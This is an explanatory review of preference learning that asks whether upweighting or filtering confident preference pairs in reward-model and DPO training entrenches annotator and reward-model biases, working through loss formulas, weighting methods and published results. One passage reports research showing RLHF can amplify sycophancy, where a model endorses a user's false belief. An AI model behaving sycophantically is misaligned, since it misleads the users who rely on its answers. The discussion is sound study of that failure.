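# Does upweighting confident preference pairs entrench annotator and reward model biases?

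## What are preference pairs, and what makes one confident?

Preference learning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on comparisons, in which a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A preference pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and the mark. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use comparisons to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or a sensible level of detail.

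Some preference pairs have clearer labels than others. For example, four annotators may all pick the same response, or they may split. Many training methods give more weight to the pairs that look most certain, or drop the rest, on the theory that doubtful labels are more likely to be wrong. But annotators may agree because they share a bias, and they may disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Favouring the pairs that look certain might therefore strengthen shared biases and lose the views on which annotators differ. Whether it does depends partly on what "certain" means, which researchers measure in several different ways.

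### From votes to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which developers sample two responses from a model and ask human labellers which they prefer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared responses from 17 models. Other developers use a language model instead of human labellers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several responses to each prompt and having another language model score them. The developers took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and selected pairs with a large difference between the two scores.

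To learn from such labels, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about how preferences arise. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a score s(x, y), and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(x, A) − s(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.43), or about 70%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same.

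A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with a single number as its output, that developers train to produce these scores. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response r, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(s(x, c) − s(x, r))

If the chosen response scores 0.85 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.36. If the annotator had picked the other response, the same scores would give a loss of 1.21. Suppose ten people vote on one pair, seven of them choose A, and each vote enters training separately. The average loss is then lowest when A scores 0.85 higher, which corresponds to a 70% probability that A is preferred and so matches its share of the vote.

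Developers next train the language model itself to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, known as the reference model. The number β sets the strength of that penalty. The ideal solution has an exact form: the trained model's probability π(y | x) for a response equals the reference model's probability π₀(y | x), multiplied by e^(s(x, y)/β) and rescaled so that all probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the score. They obtained β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and its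 loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(c | x)/π₀(c | x)] − β log[π(r | x)/π₀(r | x)] )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3.5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The difference between these changes is 8.5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.85. The model's implied probability of the recorded preference is then 70%, and the loss is again 0.36.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the DPO loss scales each pair's gradient by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. This factor is 0.30 when the model's implicit reward favors the preferred response by 0.85, and 0.05 when it favors it by 3. If the model ranks the pair backwards by 3, the factor is 0.95. Plain DPO thus already concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong, and upweighting pairs it already separates widely works against this.

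### Three signals of confidence

Agreement is the share of annotators who chose the same response. It is easy to compute but coarse, because datasets use small panels. If 70% of all possible annotators would choose response A in a pair, four annotators drawn at random will be unanimous about a quarter of the time and split two against two about as often.

Annotators can also say how strong a preference is. Wang and colleagues offered six grades, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" for each response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset with a similar scale, agreement on direction and strength together was only moderate (0.489, where 1 would be perfect) before its makers removed outlying votes. In the later dataset, annotators from one vendor mostly stated strong preferences, while those from another mostly stated weak ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the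 first vendor trained its staff to judge more strongly, though easier prompts could also explain the gap. Stated strength therefore partly reflects the annotator and their employer, as well as the responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers discard strength and record only which response won.

The remaining signal is the margin, the difference between two scores. An external margin comes from a reward model or an AI judge. An implicit margin comes from the language model being trained and is computed as the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. Human opinion affects a margin only through the labels used to train the model that produces it.

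If all annotators shared one set of scores and differed only by chance, a wider gap in quality would bring more agreement, firmer statements of preference and a larger margin from a good reward model. This is why researchers substitute one of these signals for another. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) infer preference strength from agreement, because a choice alone shows only which response an annotator prefers. They warn, however, that such proxies are often noisy and confounded with other factors.

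Annotator agreement, stated strength and reward model margin can conflict when annotators want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift are 356 and 53 words long. If two annotators call the long answer significantly better and two say the same of the short one, agreement is as low as it can be, while stated strength is at its maximum. A reward model that has learned from other pairs that detailed answers usually win might score the long answer higher by 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability that it is preferred. A developer who filters by agreement would discard this pair, but one who filters by margin would keep it as a clear example of a longer answer being better. The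 margin here is invented but realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separate the responses in disputed pairs about as decisively as in agreed ones. Conversely, if all four annotators find the same response slightly better, agreement is perfect but stated strength is low.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons, which call for different treatment. First, an annotator may make a mistake, such as overlooking a false statement in a fluent answer. Researchers call it label noise when a label differs from the one the annotator would give after careful judgment. Second, the responses may be so close in quality that the choice hardly matters. Third, the pair may be contested, meaning that the annotators have all read carefully but differ in their values, their tastes or their reading of the task.

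*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that annotators who could declare ties did so more often when the two models under comparison were closely matched (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the preference margin). When the interface forces a choice, annotators have to pick a response even where they would have called a tie.

These sources are harder to separate than the list suggests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that some labels record no preference at all. Some people answer to be cooperative, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Others interpret the question differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and in that case the researchers would fix the instructions before treating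 the disagreement as a clash of values. Inconsistency also doesn't simply average out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A vote share cannot reveal which source is at work. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for anonymous forced choices. They describe each pair by three quantities: the average lean towards one response, the part of the disagreement that persists between people, and the share of answers that express no preference. The vote fixes the first quantity and leaves the other two free within wide limits. Three quite different populations can produce the same 70–30 vote, and Saravanan and colleagues' formulas give the further measurements that would separate them:

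| Population behind a 70–30 vote | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with the first answer | Answers "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it seven times in ten | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Ordinary votes supply only the first column of numbers. Asking the same annotators the same questions again shows how much disagreement persists between people, provided that they judge afresh instead of remembering their earlier answers. Letting annotators abstain shows where preferences are missing. Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data. A rule that used only votes did little better than chance at deciding whether to clean up the labels, tailor the model to different users or ask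 for more information. When it also used repeats and abstentions, it reliably made the right decision.

Even with this richer design, an annotator who holds a false belief will repeat the same mistake, and one who misreads "helpful" will misread it twice, so both will look like members of a stable camp. Data on how annotators read may help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses and found that longer, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement, while re-reading was associated with agreement.

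Developers who act on agreement alone have to guess why annotators disagreed. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest votes on each pair and excluded the pair if even those differed widely, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The filter therefore removed both contested pairs and pairs where annotators had made mistakes.

### What counts as bias, and as entrenching it

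An annotator bias is a skew that many labels share and that does not come from the quality the developers set out to measure. A preference for long answers or flattery is a common example. Collecting more votes averages out random errors but does not remove a shared skew. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the example of annotators under psychological strain who come to favour emotionally validating responses. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the chance of choosing such a response by 15 percentage points, the share of these choices across the dataset rises from 50% to 53%, however large the dataset grows. They present this effect as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet measured it in preference data, but the arithmetic applies to any shared skew.

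The choice of annotators can also introduce bias. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these pairs, and on 9.2% they chose opposite winners. A developer who had hired only one group would have seen complete agreement on all 2,885 pairs.

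Reward model bias is a systematic preference that the model adds to those in the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from two different language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. The labels cannot explain this difference, because they were the same for both. During training on a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early and then stopped narrowing.

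To entrench a bias can accordingly mean three things. Training may inherit a tilt that the labels already have, introduce one that they lack, or amplify one by making it larger. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a model that does the same has inherited their taste, and a model that does so 75% of the time has amplified it. If the annotators were evenly split and the model favours length, training has introduced the tilt. (Christian and colleagues use "inherit" for what a reward model takes over from its base model; since the preference labels do not contain it, that case falls under "introduce" here.)

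Experiments can distinguish inherited bias from amplified bias when they measure people and models on the same material. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to change mainly one feature at a time, then compared reward models with human majorities on 100 pairs per feature. For list formatting, the models favoured the altered response about as often as people did, which is consistent with inheritance. For jargon, models and people disagreed on more than half the pairs. The training data's annotators had only slightly favoured jargon, choosing it 54.4% of the time when just one response contained it, which suggests amplification. The comparison is imperfect because different people judged the rewritten pairs and labelled the training data.

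Amplification can also happen later, when developers train the language model against the scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief, increases when the reward model scores agreeing responses sufficiently higher than correcting ones, on an average that gives the most weight to the highest scores. Optimization enlarges an advantage already present in the scores, sometimes considerably, rather than creating one. In the strain example, the shift from 50% to 53% corresponds to a score difference of 0.12. With β = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. If the reference model wrote two such responses equally often, the trained model would write the favoured one about 77% of the time.

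Preference training can inherit, introduce and amplify biases even when all pairs have equal weight. The fair test of confidence weighting is therefore to compare a model trained with it against the same model trained on the same pairs at equal weight.

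## How do training methods give confident pairs more influence?

Let d stand for the difference between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response or, in DPO, for the implicit margin. Most methods that favour confident pairs then fit one formula:

loss = −w log σ(d − m)

Standard training sets the weight w to 1 and the target gap m to 0 for every pair. Developers can raise w for confident pairs (confidence weighting) or set it to 0 for the others (filtering). They can also raise m, so that the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by more before the loss becomes small. Some methods also use a model to determine which response counts as chosen.

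A target gap keeps widening the difference d long after the model ranks the pair correctly, whereas a weight only multiplies a force that fades as d grows. Each pair pushes d upwards with a force of w σ(m − d). At d = 0.85, this force is 0.30 in standard training, 0.60 with a weight of 2 and 0.90 with a target gap of 3. At d = 3, the forces are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.50.

### Requiring a wider gap for stronger preferences

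Target gaps came into use with *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's second family of openly released models. Meta's annotators graded each preference on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the developers set a larger target gap m for stronger preferences. This method uses the annotators' stated strength of preference as the confidence signal and leaves each pair's label and weight unchanged. Ratings of single responses can also set the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2, which produce a target gap of 3.

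Meta's developers found that the gap made their reward model more accurate on clearly separable pairs, and that a larger gap helped further. The gap also pushed the scores towards two extremes. When developers then train the language model, a wider spread of scores pushes the model harder towards whatever the reward model favours, unless they raise β to compensate.

Meta later removed the target gap because it helped less and less as the company collected more data, though it still dropped pairs with similar responses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests a possible reason. It estimated preference strength with several reward models and examined the strongest pairs separately. On these pairs, the training loss fell quickly while the loss on held-out data rose, a sign that the model was memorising them. Adding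 a target gap helped little because the differences were already large. Soft labels, which replace a certain win with a probability, slowed the memorising, and combining them with a target gap worked best.

Ratings also depend on how each annotator uses the scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, therefore ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger, without asking them to rate either one. If annotators judge A's advantage over B to be larger than C's over D, the target gap for A over B becomes the implicit margin that the model being trained currently gives C over D, limited to between 0 and 10. The method holds this target constant during each update, since the model could otherwise reduce its loss by reversing its preference for C over D.

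As a side effect, this design can give pairs unequal weight, because only the stronger pair in each comparison produces an update. A pair that is the weaker one in every comparison drops out of training. When Chittepu and colleagues drew comparisons at random, strong pairs entered training more often than weak ones. In a second version, they gave each pair the same number of comparisons against weaker pairs.

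They tested both versions on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models. The table gives averages over six runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates show how often a reward model from the UltraFeedback project scored each model's responses above those from plain DPO.

| Training method | Test pairs ranked as labelled | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
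| Same target gap of 1 for all pairs | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Target gap equal to score difference | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Weight equal to score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared pairs, equal sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared pairs, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The third and fourth rows use the same pairs and scores, and the target gap improved responses more than the weight did. The two bottom rows are harder to interpret because those models trained on twice as many examples. Still, the model that reproduced the most test preferences did not write the best responses. Chittepu and colleagues suspect it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. "Weak" here means a small difference between AI scores, which does not measure whether people would disagree.

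In another experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared the pairs, starting from 5,000 preferences. The randomly sampled version beat plain DPO in 65% of comparisons, while the version with target gaps taken from the original scores beat it in 58%. However, the randomly sampled version was no better than plain DPO at ranking test pairs.

For reward models, weights have done slightly better than target gaps. The makers of HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the loss by stated strength and, as Chittepu and colleagues recount, obtained better results than with Llama 2's method. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, compared both with standard training on 80,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs for testing reward models:

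| Base model and training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, standard | 95.3 | 40.4 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Gemma, target gap | 95.8 | 37.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma, weight | 96.1 | 38.4 | 77.6 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Llama, standard | 95.5 | 49.9 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama, target gap | 97.8 | 47.6 | 81.3 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama, weight | 96.7 | 45.8 | 84.1 | 72.8 | 74.8 |

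Target gaps lowered the average for both models, while weights raised it slightly for one and lowered it slightly for the other. Both methods made the models more accurate on easy chat comparisons and less accurate on hard ones. These differences are small, but they are consistent with obvious pairs gaining influence and subtle pairs losing it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the reward models overfitted to noisy strength ratings.

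Xie and colleagues' main finding is that standard training gives pairs unequal influence even when it weights them equally. The size of an update depends on how wrong the model is about a pair and on how far apart the two responses lie in its internal representation. A refusal and a harmful answer lie farther apart than two programs that differ by one bug, so the first pair changes the model more even when the model is equally wrong about both. When Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by this distance, the averages rose to 73.6 and 77.0, higher than with either use of preference strength.

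### Discarding pairs with small margins

Filtering is simpler than adjusting the loss. It involves scoring every pair, sorting by margin and training on the pairs with the largest margins. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for it with theory and experiments in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. Their theory starts from the fact that most pairs have only one vote. If the chosen response would win a share p of many votes, the average loss over those votes differs from the loss on the one recorded vote by (1 − p)d. Collecting enough votes would solve this, but they calculate that estimating p to within ten percentage points for an evenly disputed pair takes 34 to 97 annotations, depending on the certainty required. They propose keeping the pairs with a large p instead.

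Lin and colleagues' argument has a gap. They average the squared difference over the dataset and split the result into one factor for p and another for d, which is valid only if p and d are unrelated. But they calculate p as σ(d). Substituting σ(d) for p turns the difference into (1 − σ(d))d, which is zero for a tied pair, peaks at 0.28 when d is about 1.3 and falls to 0.14 at d = 3. By this measure tied pairs do no harm, yet the filter removes them first.

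The experiments are more persuasive. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the model's two scores, trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%, and then trained language models against them. GPT-4 compared the results with the chosen responses in the test data:

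| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

The researchers picked the best subsets after seeing the results, which favours both the filtered and random subsets over the full dataset. Filtering still beat random selection by 6 to 9 percentage points. A similar filter based on implicit margins raised DPO's win rate from 67% to 74%.

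Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on test pairs about the same but raised what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Overconfidence raises this measure. A model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 0.54 if it always gives its pick a probability of 60%, and 0.70 if it is always certain. Larger differences in reward scores can still make later training more effective, which may explain the higher win rates.

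Performance tended to fall when the filter kept less than about half the data. Lin and colleagues believe the remaining pairs were so consistent that the reward model learned "a relatively simplified preference". This is close to the worry about lost views, though they did not examine which preferences were lost. They also tested the Llama 2 reward models for sycophancy and other undesirable tendencies. The results fluctuated with the amount of data, but overall the filtered models showed these tendencies somewhat less than the baseline. This is direct evidence that filtering by margin does not always strengthen bias, although the test covered only the tendencies its designers thought to include.

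A different filter combines several margins. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, call it BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection. One margin comes from an external reward model. The other is the implicit margin of a small language model after DPO training on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS converts each margin into a probability that the label is correct: 0 below a lower limit, 1 above an upper limit and a straight line in between. It then combines the probabilities:

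P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

The formula combines two probabilities of 0.9 into 0.99. If one of them drops to 0.5, the result is 0.90, and if it drops to 0.1, the result is 0.50. If it drops to 0, the result is 0 unless the other probability is 1. Developers keep the highest-ranked pairs, so a small margin from either source lowers a pair's rank. The formula assumes that the sources err independently. If both models favour long answers, it counts the same bias twice, turning two probabilities of 0.8 into 0.94.

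BeeS and the filter of Lin and colleagues also handle disagreement with the annotator differently. Lin and colleagues use the absolute difference between the two responses' scores, so a pair can stay in the data even if the reward model strongly favors the response the annotator rejected. BeeS subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and excludes pairs with negative results, which leaves only pairs where the models favor the annotator's choice.

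Deng and colleagues have evidence that many contradicted labels are harmful. They fine-tuned a model on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins and compared it with one trained on 2,000 random pairs. GPT-4 judged the responses on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts:

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
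| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Largest external margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

No single margin was reliable. The implicit margin did worse than random selection on TL;DR, and the external margin did slightly worse than random on HH-RLHF. The two were only weakly correlated. BeeS did well on all three datasets, though it did not beat the full set on HH-RLHF. In a larger test on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model, training on the 10% of pairs that BeeS selected beat training on the full dataset by about 4 points in each of four settings. Corrected for answer length, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 4.1 points.

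The theory behind BeeS is that random label errors shrink the learned scores towards zero, and that selecting pairs with large margins inflates them again. Deng and colleagues attribute the inflation to the fact that a large margin is more likely to contain an error that happens to favour the chosen response. If true differences and errors were both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an observed margin of 3 would on average consist of 1.5 points of true difference and 1.5 of error. When errors are random, this inflation only offsets the shrinkage. But if the error is a systematic bias towards long answers, the same selection fills the training data with pairs in which the long answer won.

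One remedy is to discount the margin when the responses differ in many other ways. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) divides a rescaled margin, σ(margin) − 0.5, by a distance that combines the number of word-level edits with the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. Across the paper's training datasets, the average margin correlated at 0.43 with the improvement from training, and this ratio correlated at 0.59. The worst datasets always paired a chosen response from one model with a rejected response from a weaker one. The stronger model used more emojis, and so did the models trained on its responses.

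### Relabelling and weighting with a small model

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, or CW-PO, changes both the label and the weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, begin by training a small language model as a Bradley-Terry reward model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs. The small model then scores the responses in the remaining 70%, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response. Finally, a larger model trains on these new labels with DPO or a related method, and each pair's loss carries the weight

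C = 2(σ(margin) − 0.5)

where the margin is the difference between the small model's scores. A tie gives a weight of 0, a margin of 0.85 a weight of 0.40, and a margin of 3 a weight of 0.91. The weight equals one response's predicted lead over the other, so a predicted 70–30 vote gives 0.40.

CW-PO thus joins a family of methods that use different signals and intervene at different points:

| Method | Confidence signal | What changes |
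|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* | Stated strength | Target gap |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Stated strength | Weight |
| DPO with an offset, as Chittepu and colleagues describe it | External margin | Label and target gap |
| Preferences over preferences | Comparison of two pairs, with the implicit margin for size | Target gap, and how often a pair appears |
| Filter of Lin and colleagues | External or implicit margin, ignoring its sign | Weight of one or zero |
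| BeeS | External and implicit margins | Weight of one or zero |
| CW-PO | External margin from a small model | Label and weight |

None of these methods uses agreement among annotators, so they can favour majority opinion only indirectly.

Afzali and colleagues claim that CW-PO beats training on human labels. They tested models with 125 million and 500 million parameters as annotators for models with up to 14 billion. Their main score is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's response above the starting model's. In the central comparison, they trained two larger models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and TL;DR, using DPO and two of its variants. CW-PO scored higher than training on the original labels for the same pairs in 17 of 18 cases. The average gain was 3.3 percentage points, which they report as a 5% relative improvement.

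CW-PO also did well against a model trained on all the original labels, including the 30% that it used only to train the annotator:

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-PO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
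| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

Weighting also beat filtering. On the three HH-RLHF datasets, CW-PO had an average score of 72.3, compared with 68.5 when keeping only the top 30% of pairs by the small model's margin and 67.5 when keeping the top 40%. Weighting needs no threshold, while the best threshold for filtering varied between datasets.

Each result comes from a single training run. Afzali and colleagues report the spread across three parts of the test data, which does not show how much a second run would differ. The variation between runs appears to be large. OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for both parts of HH-RLHF scores 64.4 in one of the paper's comparisons and 71.5 in another. This gap of about 7 points between two versions of the baseline is bigger than most of the reported gains. Still, the gains are in a consistent direction across many comparisons, so the whole advantage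 is unlikely to be chance.

It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the weights. The main unweighted baseline, an earlier method by Tao and Li, also relabels pairs with a small model but trains that model differently. On HH-RLHF, its annotator matched human labels only 52% to 57% of the time, while CW-PO's matched them 63% to 69% of the time. Comparing the two methods therefore mixes the effect of weights with the effect of better labels. A closer test keeps CW-PO's annotator but gives all its labels equal weight. The average score on the HH-RLHF datasets was then 66.7 for OPT-1.3B and 60.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.8 and 72.7 with weights. This suggests that weighting helps, though the same doubts about variation between runs apply.

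The small annotator model contradicts the human choice on about a third of the pairs, so it is unclear why its labels would be better. The human labels may be noisy, and the model could have learned the pattern behind them, with the weights reducing the harm from labels it is unsure about. Alternatively, the model may have learned the most common tastes in the data, which the judge happens to share. Replacing unusual choices with typical ones would then raise the score whether or not the unusual choices were mistakes.

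The evaluation cannot separate these explanations. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model whose developers filtered its training data by agreement, so it is likely to favour typical preferences. Afzali and colleagues repeated the main comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found an average gain of about 4 points over human labels, so the result does not depend on one reward model. But no people judged the responses, and the researchers did not measure results for separate groups of annotators or on contested pairs. They showed that two automated judges prefer CW-PO's outputs, but did not test whether the annotators whose choices CW-PO overruled would prefer them too.

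Afzali and colleagues call C "a well-calibrated confidence score bounded between 0 and 1". The formula guarantees the bound for any scores, even random ones, so the bound is not evidence of calibration. If the small model is well calibrated, people should choose the response it predicts about 90% of the time among pairs where it gives that response a probability of 90%. The researchers report overall accuracy and the distribution of confidence, but not accuracy at each level of confidence, which is needed to check calibration.

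An example from Afzali and colleagues suggests that high confidence can be misplaced. A user wanted to get away with not paying taxes. One response was "You can download it from your browser." The other gave a link to a website and offered more information. The small model chose the first, against the human label, with a weight of 0.9999. Afzali and colleagues present this as a clearly distinguishable pair that deserves a large weight, but it's hard to see what makes the first response better.

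The small model's confidence was also less useful in online training, where the larger model writes new responses as it learns and the small model has to judge text unlike its training data. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF, online CW-PO scored 55.1, while online DPO with a separate reward model scored 85.3. Tao and Li's unweighted method did about as badly as CW-PO, so the weights did not protect the larger model from the small model's errors.

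Afzali and colleagues tested the effect of skewed human labels. In one experiment, they flipped the labels on some pairs so that the harmful response counted as chosen, then added these pairs to the small model's training data. As the share of these pairs rose from 5% to 20%, CW-PO's harmlessness score fell from 69.3 to 65.1. The unweighted baseline fell further, from 70.1 to 62.2. In another experiment, four fifths of the labels concerned harmlessness and one fifth helpfulness. Compared with an even split, the helpfulness score dropped by 3.1 points with CW-PO and by 4.1 with the baseline.

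CW-PO therefore inherited the skew in both experiments, but there is no sign that the weights amplified it. The comparison is again imperfect because the baseline used a less accurate annotator. The flipped labels also differ from an ordinary annotator bias because they made up at most a fifth of the data. A taste that most annotators share would appear throughout the labels, so the small model would probably be more confident about it.

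## When does a weight change what the model learns?

Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive number does not always change the final model. Whether it does depends on how much pairs share parameters, what the labels record, and how long training lasts.

### Pairs with separate margins

Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers response A to response B, that every vote enters training, and that the model can choose the margin d between A and B without affecting any other pair. With a weight of w, the average loss is

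loss = −w [p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))]

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin d is w(σ(d) − p), which is zero when σ(d) = p. The best margin is therefore logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the weight w. For a 70–30 vote, it is 0.85 whether the weight is 0.1 or 10. A larger weight makes the loss steeper on both sides of that margin, so training reaches it sooner.

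This holds only for positive weights that treat all votes on a pair alike. Filtering gives some pairs a weight of zero, so their margins depend only on the other pairs and the starting point. A weight that depends on whether a model agrees with the label changes the best margin, because it gives more weight to one side of the vote.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the more general result that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between vote shares and predictions, where each pair counts in proportion to how often the data compares it. A model that can match all the vote shares at once will do so, however often each pair appears. Otherwise, it minimizes the average mismatch, so the frequencies affect what it learns. They don't discuss confidence weights, but giving a pair a weight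 of 2 changes the loss exactly as including it twice would, so their theorem should apply.

In their simulations, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. When they altered the votes so that no set of scores could reproduce them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. A weight can change what the model learns in this second case, even with unlimited data.

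### Pairs that share parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so fitting some pairs better often means fitting others worse. In an invented example, a reward model has one parameter that adds the same margin d in favour of any response containing a safety warning. Half of the relevant pairs are about medicines, and 90% of annotators prefer the response with the warning. The other half are about rock climbing, and only 40% prefer it.

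The model now fits the weighted average of the two vote shares. With equal weights, this is 65%. With weights of |2p − 1|, which measure how lopsided each vote is, the medicine pairs get 0.8 and the climbing pairs 0.2. The climbing pairs' share of the total weight falls from a half to a fifth, so the average rises to 80%. Most annotators dislike warnings about climbing, so the model already predicted the wrong preference for these pairs, and weighting makes it more confident in that prediction.

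Weighting can reverse the model's preference. If 85% of the pairs were about climbing, equal weights would give 47.5%, a slight preference against warnings, while confidence weights would give 61%, a preference for them.

If the model had a second parameter that distinguished climbing from medicine, it could fit 90% and 40% separately, and the weights would no longer matter. Large language models can tell these topics apart, but they may still carry behavior learned on one topic over to another, especially on prompts unlike those in the training data. We can't infer from a model's size how often this happens.

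Sharing also occurs within a single prompt, because Bradley-Terry gives each response one score. Suppose 55% of people prefer a short answer to either of two long ones, while 95% prefer the first long answer to the second, which contains an error. Three comparisons then depend on only two independent score differences. Fitting the scores by calculation gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Votes | Equal weights | Confidence weights |
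|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer over first long answer | 55% | 39% | 28% |
| Short answer over second long answer | 55% | 71% | 82% |
| First long answer over second long answer | 95% | 79% | 92% |

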